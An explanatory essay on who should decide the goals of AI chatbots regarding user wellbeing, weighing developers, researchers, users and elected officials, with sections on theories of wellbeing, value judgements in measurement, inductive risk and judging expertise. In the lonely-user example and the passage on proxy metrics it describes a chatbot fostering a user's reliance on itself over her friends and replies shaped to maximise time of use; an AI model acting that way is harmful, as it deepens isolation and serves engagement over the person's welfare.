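# Who should set the goals of AI systems: AI developers' competence to judge human wellbeing, and the claims of elected officials

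## What the dispute is about

An AI system that gives advice, entertains people or keeps them company has to act on some view of what is good for them. Its goals are whatever its makers train it, instruct it or measure it to achieve, even if nobody has written them down. For example, a company that rewards its chatbot for long conversations has given it the goal of prolonging them. AI developers (the engineers, researchers and executives of the companies that build these systems) currently set most of these goals, and the dispute is over whether they should.

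The dispute is partly about competence, or whether AI developers know enough about wellbeing, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person, to judge it on behalf of strangers. It is also about legitimacy, the right to make decisions that bind or shape other people. Neither competence nor legitimacy guarantees the other. Elected officials have the most obvious claim to legitimacy, but being elected doesn't show that they know much about wellbeing.

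### A lonely user

Suppose a person tells a chatbot that she feels like giving up on people and may stop talking to her friends because they never understand her. The chatbot can keep her company, which is probably what she came for, or urge her to call one of the friends. Leaving the friends out of the reply is also a choice, even if it is an accidental result of training that nobody at the company decided on.

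OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, includes almost exactly this conversation as a worked example in its *Model Spec* (2025), its published account of how its models should behave. In the approved answer, the chatbot sympathises, allows that a little break from people can be fine, warns that talking to no one may leave her lonelier in the long run, and suggests telling her friends how she feels. In the answer OpenAI labels a violation, the chatbot agrees that people let you down and invites her to rely on it instead. OpenAI places the rule behind the example at what it calls root level, so neither the user nor a business that builds on the model can switch it off. That is a little surprising, because OpenAI also writes that it prefers to place instructions at the lowest level, where users can easily override them, to avoid being paternalistic (steering people's choices for their own good).

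Anthropic, a rival company whose chatbot is Claude, reaches a similar answer using a different test. *Claude's Constitution* treats reliance on the chatbot as acceptable if it is reliance the person "would endorse on reflection". If someone leans on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while showing that it cares about her having other good sources of support. OpenAI's rule protects her ties to other people regardless of what she thinks of them, while Anthropic's test depends on what she would think if she considered the matter properly.

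The case for simply keeping her company has some merit. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay from inside OpenAI, grants that a chatbot's steady, non-judgmental attention can feel like companionship to someone lonely or upset, and counts companionship and being heard among people's real needs. The user may also have no friend to call, a possibility the worked example leaves out.

According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, after training it to notice when someone treats it as a primary source of emotional support and to encourage contact with real people. OpenAI reported that the new model gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. Those figures come from internal evaluations and clinicians' review, so they measure progress towards OpenAI's own standard, not whether users were better off. Someone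 who typed the same sentence in September and again in late October could have received different advice, and users had no say in the change.

Such conversations are a small share of general chatbot use. Anthropic found that companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of conversations with Claude, though people seeking counsel also talked to it about persistent loneliness. The share is presumably much higher on apps built for companionship. But OpenAI writes of systems with hundreds of millions of users, so even a rare kind of conversation involves many people.

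### How goals enter a system, and who controls them

AI systems acquire some of their goals through ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or score a model's answers, the company trains a second model to predict those scores, and it then adjusts the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. If the raters like the warm reply that leaves out the friends, the chatbot shifts towards such replies even if no one has formed a view about loneliness. OpenAI tried to guide the raters with its *LLM Specification*, a 2024 draft intended as a guideline for researchers and data annotators producing this kind of training data. Anthropic relies less on raters. According to Fortune (2026), Claude critiques and revises its own responses during training using written principles. This shifts influence from the raters' tastes to the written principles. Under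 both methods the company keeps control, because it decides what the raters see and what the principles are, and the raters' own preferences matter mainly where the guidance runs out.

A behaviour specification is a developer's written statement of how its model should behave, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published one. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how OpenAI drafts its specification. Anyone at the company can propose changes, and dozens of people have contributed text. A group from several departments, including research, engineering, product, policy, legal and communications, approves the result. The public can send feedback, but approval remains with the company. Authorship of Anthropic's document is more concentrated. Amanda Askell wrote most of it and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts. Three other named people, many unnamed people and several Claude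 models also contributed.

CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* describes Askell as one of Anthropic's in-house philosophers, and ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* mentions help from outside experts in law, psychology and philosophy. The common picture of engineers deciding what is good for everybody is therefore not quite right. The company still chose the experts and kept the final decision, and whether their expertise amounts to knowledge of wellbeing is a separate question.

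Product metrics are harder to see from outside. A team that judges each new version by minutes of use, or by how often people click a thumbs-up, is using a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters. If the metric is minutes of use, a reply that keeps the lonely user typing will tend to score higher than one that sends her to the phone. OpenAI has committed itself to optimising responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", so somebody at OpenAI has to decide which hours with ChatGPT are beneficial. The tests it published alongside that commitment check what the model writes, not the targets set for product teams. In describing its changes to sensitive conversations, OpenAI also announced that it had added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models, so at least one of its measurements now discourages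 maximising use alone.

Default settings determine what the system does when nobody has told it otherwise. A business that has built its own product on the model often sits between the AI developer and the user. Anthropic calls this business an operator (OpenAI calls it a developer, which is easily confused with the AI developer). Operators can change many defaults. For example, if an operator instructs Claude not to discuss emotionally difficult topics even when people ask, Anthropic wants Claude to comply, because a business could plausibly have a good reason for the instruction and the potential for harm is low. A lonely user who confides in a shop's customer-service assistant may therefore get neither company nor encouragement to see her friends. OpenAI also gives operators wide latitude, trusting that those who restrict their users too heavily will lose out to competitors. Users can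 adjust tone, format and much else, but only within the limits that the AI developer and the operator set.

Law is the one route that elected officials control directly. When CBS News reported on Anthropic in November 2025, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial AI developers to test their systems for safety, which left the companies largely to police themselves. This describes only American federal law on safety testing, not state law, other countries' laws, or older law on negligence or consumer protection. Law also shapes the companies' own documents. OpenAI lists protection from legal and reputational harm among the aims of its specification, and its root-level rules are partly there to stop models from breaking the law. A legislature could therefore change what a chatbot tells the lonely user without writing any rule about loneliness, by making companies legally liable for certain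 kinds of answer.

### Three theories of wellbeing

Whoever controls these routes needs some idea of what a good outcome for the user is, and philosophers give three main kinds of answer.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. A hedonist advising OpenAI would ask how this woman is likely to feel, tonight and over the next year, if the chatbot keeps talking to her, compared with how she would feel if she rang a friend. If the chat soothes her and her friends really do make her miserable, the chatbot should keep talking. If long evenings with a chatbot leave people like her feeling worse months later, it should urge her to call a friend. On this view, friendship matters only for the good feeling it brings.

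Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. On the simplest version, the chatbot should do as she asks and drop the subject of friends. But she spoke on a bad evening, and many desire theorists would consider what she would want if she were calmer and better informed, which is close to Anthropic's test of reflection. This version favours asking her whether she wants to put things right with her friends or is really done with them, rather than pushing her either way.

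Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The lists differ, but they often include health, knowledge and close relationships. Anyone whose list includes friendship has a reason to urge her to make the call, even if it will be awkward and she doesn't feel like it. Many lists also include autonomy, which is a reason not to urge her too hard. The theory has no agreed weights for trading one good against another.

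For a typical lonely person, all three theories may well support the same advice, if friends would cheer her up and she'd be glad to have them. In other cases they lead to different advice. One user might have no close friends, have thought about it for a year, enjoy her evenings with the chatbot and want more of them. A hedonist and a desire theorist would see no problem, but an objective-list theorist would think that she is missing something and that a good adviser would raise it. Another user might badly want her old friends back but come away wretched from every attempt to reconnect. A desire theorist would help her keep trying, while a hedonist might suggest that she stop. More data on loneliness would not resolve either case, because the theorists could agree on every fact about the user and still disagree about what is good for her.

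OpenAI's rule fits the objective list theory best. It forbids any relationship with the chatbot that undermines the user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions", and a desire theory makes it hard to justify protecting that desire in someone who would be content to lose it. Probably no one at OpenAI deliberately chose a theory of wellbeing. But the company accepts that "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in ethics, and that without written rules such decisions would be left to the model.

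### "Who elected you?"

The question of who should make such choices reached a large audience through the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, which broadcast Anderson Cooper's interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 16 November 2025 (Fortune 2025; Quartz). (A Townhall commentary quotes more of the exchange but dates it a year too late.) Cooper said that nobody had voted for such a massive change to society. Amodei agreed, and said that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies". Cooper asked, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?", referring to OpenAI's chief executive. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied. He gave his discomfort as one reason he has always argued for regulation.

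Amodei's concession was only about legitimacy, and he did not say that his company judges badly. He and Cooper were also discussing AI as a whole, in a programme about jobs, misuse and loss of control over the technology. Someone could think that a company needs a public mandate to disrupt the labour market but not to decide how its chatbot talks to lonely people, so applying the exchange to wellbeing requires a further argument.

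People who have thought about that further argument give several answers to the question of who should decide:

- AI developers should, because they understand the systems and can correct a mistake quickly. Townhall's commentator defends a market version of this view, in which the companies answer to customers and to a government that regulates the effects of what they build, and adds that a vote can confer legitimacy without competence.
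- Wellbeing researchers should, meaning the psychologists, economists, clinicians and others who study wellbeing empirically. They have evidence about what helps lonely people, where a product team may have only a hunch.
- Users should, each for herself. She knows her own life better than any company does, and she has to live with the result.
- Elected officials should, because a choice that reaches millions of people needs their consent, and voters can remove a legislator. A neighbouring proposal comes from Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, who want Anthropic to anchor its undefined ethical terms in human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.
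- No single group should, and the decisions ought to be divided: a legislature might set the outer limits, researchers supply the evidence, and users choose within what remains. The companies' layered rules already have roughly this shape, except that the company has put itself at the top.

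## Separating the questions inside a choice of goals

A goal for an AI system can look like a single decision when it really contains several. Take the goal behind OpenAI's worked example, that a chatbot should encourage a lonely user to keep up with her friends. Anyone who adopts it has to answer four questions:

- Technical: can the company get the system to do this reliably, without also nagging people who are perfectly content?
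- Empirical: what happens to users when it does? They might ring their friends, ignore the advice, or switch to a chatbot that doesn't give it.
- Evaluative: is that effect good for them, and is it worth what it costs, such as a conversation that feels less warm?
- Authority: who may settle the matter for everybody who uses the system?

Each question needs its own kind of evidence or argument. OpenAI's internal tests of its updated ChatGPT bear only on the technical question. A trial that followed users for six months could answer the empirical question, but no trial alone could establish how much warmth is worth giving up for a given amount of friendship. Even someone who knew that would still need to justify imposing her answer on strangers.

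### The technical and normative parts of alignment

The four questions extend a common distinction in research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, then at the AI company DeepMind, divides alignment into two parts. The technical part is how to encode values or principles in a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do. The normative part is which values or principles, if any, people ought to encode. He also discusses who has the right to choose them under the normative part. It helps to separate the question of who has that right from the evaluative question, because two people can agree about what is good for a lonely user and disagree about whether a company may act on it.

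Some researchers have hoped to avoid choosing values by having the system work them out from people's behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, a system observes what people do and infers what they are trying to achieve. Gabriel replies that somebody still has to choose whose behaviour the system studies and whether to leave out people who behave badly. He relies on the distinction between facts and values. People can be mistaken in what they do and in what they believe is right, so we can't work out what a system ought to do from a record of either alone. If the lonely user opens the chatbot every night for a month, the company can tell from its logs that she opened it, but not whether she would defend the habit or wishes she could break it.

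In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) argue that two training methods companies use now, reinforcement learning from human feedback and training on written principles, both address the technical problem of alignment. Either method can implement values chosen by experts or by the public. So training a chatbot on thousands of people's ratings does not amount to consulting the public about the chatbot's goals.

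Gabriel doubts, though, that the two parts are independent, so that engineers could solve the technical problem first and load whatever values people like afterwards. He calls this idea the "simple thesis". His doubt comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a numerical reward over time. This is close in structure to utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. It is less obvious how to train such a system to respect a right, because a right limits what one may do to a person even when breaking it would raise the total. The available methods may therefore make some values easier to encode than others. Companies can now write a right into a model's principles in plain English, which probably weakens this worry, but the model may still not respect it.

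*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) gives a more mundane reason for the same doubt, which is that data about some goals costs more or is less reliable than data about others. This matters a great deal for wellbeing. A company collects minutes of use automatically, but it has to ask a user whether she saw her friends at the weekend, and she may forget or refuse to answer. A team that trains on the data it already has may end up with minutes of use as its goal without anyone having argued that they are good for people.

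The distinction has limits even as a way of organising research. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, says that separating the parts helps authors narrow a paper's scope but obscures how the parts interact. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that recognising a normative dimension does not show how to decide which values should prevail. Similarly, the four-question split can help people find out what they disagree about, but it does not settle the disagreement.

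### Two assistants

In an invented example, a company has built two versions of an assistant and tried each on a large group of users. It scores both versions from 0 to 100 on how satisfied users are with their conversations and on how much contact users have with friends and family.

| | User satisfaction | Social contact |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 80 | 50 |
| Assistant B | 70 | 65 |

People enjoy A more, but B's users see more of other people. To choose between them, the company has to decide how much each score matters. Let w be the weight on satisfaction, somewhere between 0 and 1, which leaves 1 − w for social contact. The overall scores are:

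- Assistant A: 80w + 50(1 − w) = 50 + 30w
- Assistant B: 70w + 65(1 − w) = 65 + 5w

A is the better choice if 50 + 30w is greater than 65 + 5w, which means w must be greater than 0.6. A manager who puts 70% of the weight on satisfaction should therefore release A, and one who weights the two equally should release B.

Suppose a more careful survey puts B's contact score at 55. B's total becomes 55 + 15w, and A scores higher when w exceeds one third. The manager who weights the scores equally should now switch to A, even though she hasn't changed her mind about what matters. If B's contact score were 45, B would score lower than A on both measures and the weight would make no difference. So measurement can change the right decision, and occasionally it settles the decision whatever the weight.

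The company can't determine the weight w by measurement alone. It could ask users how much they care about each thing and find that the average answer is 0.7. But before it can use 0.7 as w, it has to decide that users' own priorities should govern the choice, and that everyone should get the average user's priorities.

Even a published weight means little without the scale. The threshold for w is B's lead on contact divided by the sum of the two leads, which is 15/(15 + 10) = 0.6 in the original table. If the company had counted contact in units half the size, the same users would have scored 100 and 130, and B's lead would have been 30. The threshold would then have been 0.75, so a weight of 0.7 would have favoured B instead of A. An outsider would need to know how many phone calls or visits a point of social contact represents to judge whether 0.7 is reasonable.

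Adding the scores together is a value judgement too, because it assumes that enough satisfaction can make up for any loss of contact. Gabriel mentions an alternative view, which aims to give people enough of certain goods rather than to maximise a total. A company that took this view might refuse to release any assistant that scored below 60 for contact. It would choose B from the original table whatever the value of w, and after the second survey it would release neither.

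Facebook has made a real choice of roughly this kind. *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, a guest post for Partnership on AI, which Facebook helps to fund, reconstructs what happened. In 2017 Facebook cited research finding that contact with friends on social media can be good for people, while passive scrolling may make them feel worse. It then told its product teams to aim for "meaningful social interactions". Thousands of people on a survey panel told the company which content they had found meaningful, and Facebook added a model that predicted such interactions to the system that ranks posts.

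The technical step evidently had some effect. Facebook estimated that a related change to its video product cut time spent on the site by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day. Its willingness to give up some use, at least in the short term, partly answers the evaluative question. On the empirical question, the company never published an account of whether anyone's wellbeing improved. On the question of authority, users supplied the training data, but Facebook did not ask them whether meaningful interactions were the right thing to measure.

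### Values inside the measurements

Value judgements can enter the two assistants' scores as well as w, even though the scores look like plain facts. Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, argues that findings about wellbeing are "mixed claims". These are empirical claims about a cause or a statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. "This app raises wellbeing" is a mixed claim because nobody can test it without first taking a view on what wellbeing is.

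According to Alexandrova, psychologists commonly use one of three definitions of wellbeing: the hedonist one, satisfaction with one's life as a whole, or flourishing, which includes things like competence, relationships and a sense of meaning. Choosing one rules out certain findings in advance. For example, someone who grumbles about everything can't score well on a life-satisfaction questionnaire, nor can a tormented artist who stands by her choices score well on a measure of mood.

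Researchers often inherit such a definition from the people who founded their field, so they may never notice that they have made a value judgement. Even the invented contact score contains value judgements, because whoever writes the questionnaire has to decide whether contact includes a phone call that ends in a quarrel, or an hour in a group chat with strangers.

Alexandrova rejects the idea that researchers can avoid value judgements by including the definition of wellbeing in their findings. She develops this idea from the work of the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who wanted to keep value judgements out of science. A researcher would claim only that if wellbeing is life satisfaction, then the app raises it, and readers could accept or reject the definition for themselves. But researchers would still have to choose which definitions to study. They can't simply use the community's own, because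 its members disagree, and they can't use every definition, because religious and philosophical traditions offer too many to test.

Alexandrova objects to a division of labour in which philosophers or elected bodies define wellbeing and scientists do the rest, because value judgements keep coming up long after a study has begun. For example, researchers on child wellbeing have to distinguish healthy from unhealthy parental involvement. She adds that researchers learn about values from the facts they study. Developmental psychologists came to regard secure attachment as crucial to a child's wellbeing partly because they knew what growing up in institutions did to orphans. Excluding such researchers from discussions of values would waste what they know.

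The conditional form seems more useful than Alexandrova allows. A reader who thinks life satisfaction is a poor guide to wellbeing can discount a finding stated in terms of it, but she can't do that with a claim that mentions only wellbeing. The form doesn't help with the many small judgements inside a study, though, because listing them all would make the condition very long.

### How much evidence is enough

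Values can also enter when a researcher decides whether to believe a result. The philosopher Richard Rudner set out the classic argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject it. Rudner held that this depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, we would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

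Suppose, in another invented example, that a study gives a 50% chance that a companion chatbot makes lonely users lonelier, and the company has to decide whether to change the product. One manager thinks that overlooking a real harm would be four times as bad as changing the product needlessly. If p is the probability of harm, she should act when 4p is greater than 1 − p, or when p exceeds 0.2. Her colleague thinks that a needless change would be four times as bad as overlooking a real harm, so he should act only when p exceeds 0.8. At 50%, she would change the product and he would leave it alone, even though both have read the study correctly.

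Critics of Rudner have tried to spare scientists such value judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes two attempts. Richard Jeffrey proposed that scientists should only assess the probabilities of hypotheses and let others accept or reject them. Isaac Levi argued that a scientist who follows her profession's standards, such as a 5% threshold for statistical significance, needn't weigh the consequences herself. Levi's answer moves the value judgement from the individual to the profession, but users did not choose the profession's standards either, so the question of authority remains.

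Rudner had already answered the proposal to report only probabilities. He wrote that announcing that a hypothesis has probability p means accepting another hypothesis, that its probability is p. This reply is a bit quick, because a manager who hears "50%" can still apply her own view of how bad a mistake would be, and she can't if the researcher tells her only that the chatbot is safe. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, published online by Cambridge University Press in 2022, concedes that Rudner's critics were right about his argument. It then gives a new argument for his conclusion as it applies to scientists who advise policy makers, based partly on the form in which they have to communicate their results.

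Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), probably offers a better defence, because she looks at decisions researchers make before they have any probability to report. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, and looked for liver tumours. Pathologists have evaluated the same slides of liver tissue at least three times and found different numbers of tumours. Seven pathologists did the third evaluation in 1990, at the paper industry's request. They could not agree on how to classify the slides, so they took a majority vote. Maine relaxed its regulation of dioxins afterwards.

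A pathologist who classifies every borderline slide as harmless will miss some cancers, and the public may get too little protection. If she classifies them all as malignant, industry may face unnecessary rules. Hiding which rats had received which dose would normally reduce the problem, but here the livers at the two higher doses also showed signs of poisoning, so the pathologists could recognise them. The estimated cancer risk that an official reads already reflects these decisions, and the official can't weigh errors she doesn't know about. Douglas uses this to argue against the view that only those who apply science should consider the consequences of its mistakes.

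The same argument applies to tests of AI systems. Clinicians who grade a chatbot's replies for signs of unhealthy reliance will presumably meet borderline cases too, and a lenient grader will make the product look safer than a strict one. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies Rudner's and Douglas's reasoning to a contest in predicting people's life outcomes, where the models did poorly. If researchers wrongly conclude that such outcomes are hard to predict, governments may pass up policies that would have worked better. If they wrongly conclude the opposite, governments may waste money on algorithms that harm the people they were supposed to help.

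Inductive risk and mixed claims are different problems. The claim "Users of assistant B make more phone calls" contains almost no value judgement, but a researcher can still accept it on too little evidence. "Assistant B improves wellbeing" would contain a value judgement even if the evidence were perfect. It is still worth asking which of the four questions a given study has answered. But both problems make it harder to give each question to a separate group of people, because the psychologists a company hires to find out the facts will also make some of the value judgements.

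### Keeping those judgements in check

The simplest response is to state the judgements openly. Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about their value judgements, because otherwise they would make them haphazardly. Alexandrova agrees, and notes that one sentence in a paper's methods section is sometimes enough, such as one defining wellbeing as a favourable ratio of positive to negative emotions. This is harder when researchers have no definition to state. Some indices of child wellbeing combine infant mortality, vaccination, school attendance and a few other statistics, but the researchers who compile them don't claim that a child's wellbeing consists of these things. A company that released assistant A could publish the weight it chose, its definition of social contact and the strength of evidence it required. It could still choose badly, but outsiders could see what to object to.

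Researchers can also test whether a result holds under other reasonable definitions of wellbeing. Alexandrova hopes that good measures of child wellbeing will pass this test, because they pick out conditions that help children grow up happier, healthier and better connected to others, and all the main theories of wellbeing count those outcomes as good. As an example of a result that fails, she cites a 2010 article in which Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that a high income improves how people evaluate their lives but not their emotional wellbeing. Whether economic growth promotes wellbeing therefore depends on which of the two a government measures.

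Suppose every critic of the company would set w between 0.4 and 0.8. If assistant B's contact score is 55, they should all prefer assistant A, so they don't need to agree on the weight. If B's score is 65, the threshold of 0.6 falls within their range, so which assistant each critic should prefer depends on the weight they choose.

When a result does depend on contested values, Alexandrova wants the people it affects to help choose the measure, along with researchers and policy makers. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, a short summary of her work, she writes that the legitimacy of wellbeing science depends on openness, on including the relevant people and on attending to conflicts of value, rather than on getting wellbeing right. Her example is the UK's Office for National Statistics, which between 2010 and 2012 asked the public whether its proposed measures of national wellbeing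 were complete and well balanced. The office settled on a broad mix that included happiness, life satisfaction, life expectancy and educational achievement.

Alexandrova admits that fuller public deliberation would be expensive and might not work. The Partnership on AI's contributor thinks Facebook should have consulted people about its metric, but isn't sure how a company would put such a question to a billion users. The statistics office had an easier task in one respect. It dealt with disagreement largely by including as many indicators as it practically could, and a government can look at a long list of indicators without adding them up. A chatbot has to give the lonely user one reply or another, so the people who train it have to decide how much weight each consideration gets.

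## Testing a claim to expertise about wellbeing

A company deciding how its chatbot should answer lonely users could ask a clinical psychologist, an economist who studies happiness, a moral philosopher or one of its own product managers. Each might claim to know what is good for people, and they might well disagree. The executive choosing between them usually can't tell who is right, and neither can an official or a user who wants to judge her choice. They need a way to decide whom to believe without already knowing the answer.

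### Choosing between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines an expert as someone who has a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject, more than the vast majority of people have, and the skill to answer new questions with them. Someone who knows only slightly more than a badly misinformed public doesn't qualify. Goldman also allows a weaker sense of the word, in which an expert knows a field's evidence and arguments thoroughly but may be wrong about the answers.

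Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a lay person might have when two experts disagree:

- the arguments each expert gives for her own view and against her rival's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people who know the field think of them, including the qualifications they have earned
- any interest or bias that could distort their judgement
- how often each has been right in the past

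Lay people often can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or how strongly they support her conclusion, so her arguments are of limited help in judging her expertise. Even *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later challenge to Goldman's approach, holds that lay people have no hope of settling experts' disputes by assessing the issue themselves. But they can notice when one expert has an answer to every objection and her rival never does. Goldman counts this as modest evidence that she knows more. He is warier of quick and fluent answers, because a well-coached witness can give those too.

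Counting the experts on each side can mislead, because some may just be repeating others. Goldman shows this with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its companion app makes lonely users lonelier. A psychologist then warns that it does. If she would give this warning 80% of the time when it was true and 40% when it was false, her warning doubles the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, raising the probability to 67%. If a second psychologist, equally reliable and working from separate evidence, gives the same warning, the odds double again to 4:1, or 80%.

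But if the second psychologist believes whatever the first tells him, he would have agreed with her whether or not the warning was true, and the probability stays at 67%. It also stays there if he follows her only half the time, as long as he is no more likely to follow her when she is right. Ten psychologists who all rely on the same study may therefore provide little more evidence than the study does. When experts are more evenly split, a small group whose members reached their views separately can provide stronger evidence than a larger group who followed someone else.

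Goldman treats qualifications as another form of agreement. Universities and professional bodies certify people who have mastered the methods and beliefs that the certifiers consider fundamental, so a qualification is only as reliable as those methods and beliefs. He cites Robyn Dawes, whose 1994 book *House of Cards* argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was scientifically doubtful despite their credentials. That criticism is more than thirty years old, but it is a reason to ask what a clinician's licence certifies.

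Interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman reports a 1999 study that compared published research on new cancer drugs sponsored by drug companies with research sponsored by non-profit organisations. The non-profit studies reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, and the company studies only 5%. Part of the gap could reflect which drugs the companies chose to study, so it doesn't prove that anyone distorted a result. A reader still has reason to discount a single favourable company study somewhat. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder to spot, because colleagues asked for a second opinion have it too.

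Goldman thinks past success may be the best evidence of expertise. He argues that lay people can sometimes recognize it even if they couldn't have answered the question themselves, because a question that is hard at one time can be easy later. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Likewise, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can see whether it works after the mechanic leaves. Once lay people have identified a few experts this way, they can reasonably give some trust to the people those experts train or recommend.

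Some claims about wellbeing pass this test. If a psychologist predicts that users whose chatbot encourages them to ring their friends will report more visits in three months, the company can wait and count the reported visits. But if she predicts that their lives will go better, a hedonist and an objective-list theorist could look at the same users after three months and disagree about whether she was right.

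### When to trust experience

Most people who claim to understand wellbeing have never published a prediction. They rely on experience, such as a therapist's twenty years of seeing patients or a manager's feel for what users want. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when professionals' intuitions deserve trust. They expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong and Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuition was impressively good, but they mostly agreed.

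Both accept that skilled intuition is a kind of recognition. A nurse who senses that a newborn is seriously ill has picked up signs she has seen before, even if she can't say what they are. People can therefore develop such a skill only if the environment is regular enough to provide reliable signs and they practice in it for a long time with prompt, clear feedback.

Chess meets both conditions easily. The rules never change, and a player usually finds out within hours whether her plan worked. Kahneman and Klein cite estimates that a master practises for about 10,000 hours and learns to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which let her spot a good move almost at once.

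Weather is less predictable, but an environment can be regular without being certain. Kahneman and Klein give poker as an example, because a good player learns to recognise favourable bets even though she loses some of them. A forecaster learns in a similar way, since she finds out the next day whether it rained. Forecasters do better at routine predictions of temperature and rain than at predicting hail, which presumably gives them fewer chances to learn. Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule in most professions. It makes it hard to say whether someone is an expert on wellbeing as a whole.

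Some judgements about whether a life is going well are also easier to learn than others. Almost anyone can hear tension or tiredness in a familiar voice on the phone, and can check by asking. Judgements about the longer term are much harder to learn. Kahneman suggests that psychotherapists may know a lot about a patient and get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, but that feedback on their long-term failures is late, sparse and ambiguous. In a 1992 review that he and Klein discuss, James Shanteau listed clinical psychologists and psychiatrists among the professions whose experienced members performed poorly, and livestock judges and test pilots among those whose experienced members performed well.

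Even with better feedback, advisers who hold different theories of wellbeing could draw opposite lessons from the same result, whereas chess players agree on what checkmate is. If the advisers settled on one definition, such as reported life satisfaction, practice could make them skilled at predicting that, but not necessarily at judging how well someone's life is going.

Feedback can also be plentiful but misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he infected them and made his own predictions come true. An adviser makes a milder version of this mistake if she encourages people to depend on her and then takes their constant return as proof that she helps them.

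Confidence is also weak evidence of expertise. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain. He and Klein conclude that outsiders should judge a person's expertise by the environment she learned in and her chances to learn from it, rather than by how sure she sounds.

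The two conditions apply to intuition, so failing them doesn't disqualify someone who has collected and analysed data. Statistical analysis can often detect weak patterns that people miss. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgements with those of a formula or other mechanical rule. The mechanical method did better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no difference in the other 65. The formulas were often wrong too, but they used weak evidence consistently. So someone whose hunches about loneliness deserve little trust may still have done a good study of it.

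### Crossing into another field

Many people who give opinions on wellbeing are experts in something else. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) describes an epistemic trespasser as someone who is competent in one field but passes judgement in another, where they lack either the evidence or the skills to interpret it. His main example is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Trials did not support this claim. Ballantyne accepts that people may investigate fields outside their own, and objects only when they draw confident conclusions about them.

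Obvious cases like Pauling's are probably less important than what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from two or more fields. Whether a chatbot should steer lonely people towards their friends is one of these. Answering it takes some knowledge of psychology, statistics and how the system behaves, as well as a view about what makes a life go well. An engineer who answers it confidently is trespassing, and so is a psychologist who has never thought about theories of wellbeing, or a philosopher who hasn't read the research on loneliness.

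Ballantyne considers three defences that a trespasser might offer. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute, as most of us would say of astrology. This is sometimes true, but outsiders are quick to dismiss fields they know little about. The second is that the trespasser's own evidence settles the question, but then it is odd that specialists are still arguing about it. The third is that the trespasser's skills carry over to the other field, which Ballantyne expects to be among the most common.

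He tests the claim that skills carry over against experiments on learning. In one, schoolboys in Cincinnati shot at a target under water. Those who had first heard an explanation of refraction adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth. So skills can carry over when the new task has the same underlying structure, but they carry over less well as the tasks become less alike. In another study, historians who had not specialised in American history interpreted documents about the Battle of Lexington better than high school students did, though not as well as specialists.

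People also apply a skill where it doesn't belong. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters gave a number. One boy who had answered 36 explained that this was the kind of thing you do in such problems. Similarly, someone used to improving whatever score she is given could try to raise a measure of wellbeing without asking whether doing so makes sense. And people who make judgments outside their expertise tend not to notice their mistakes, because they lack the knowledge they would need to see them.

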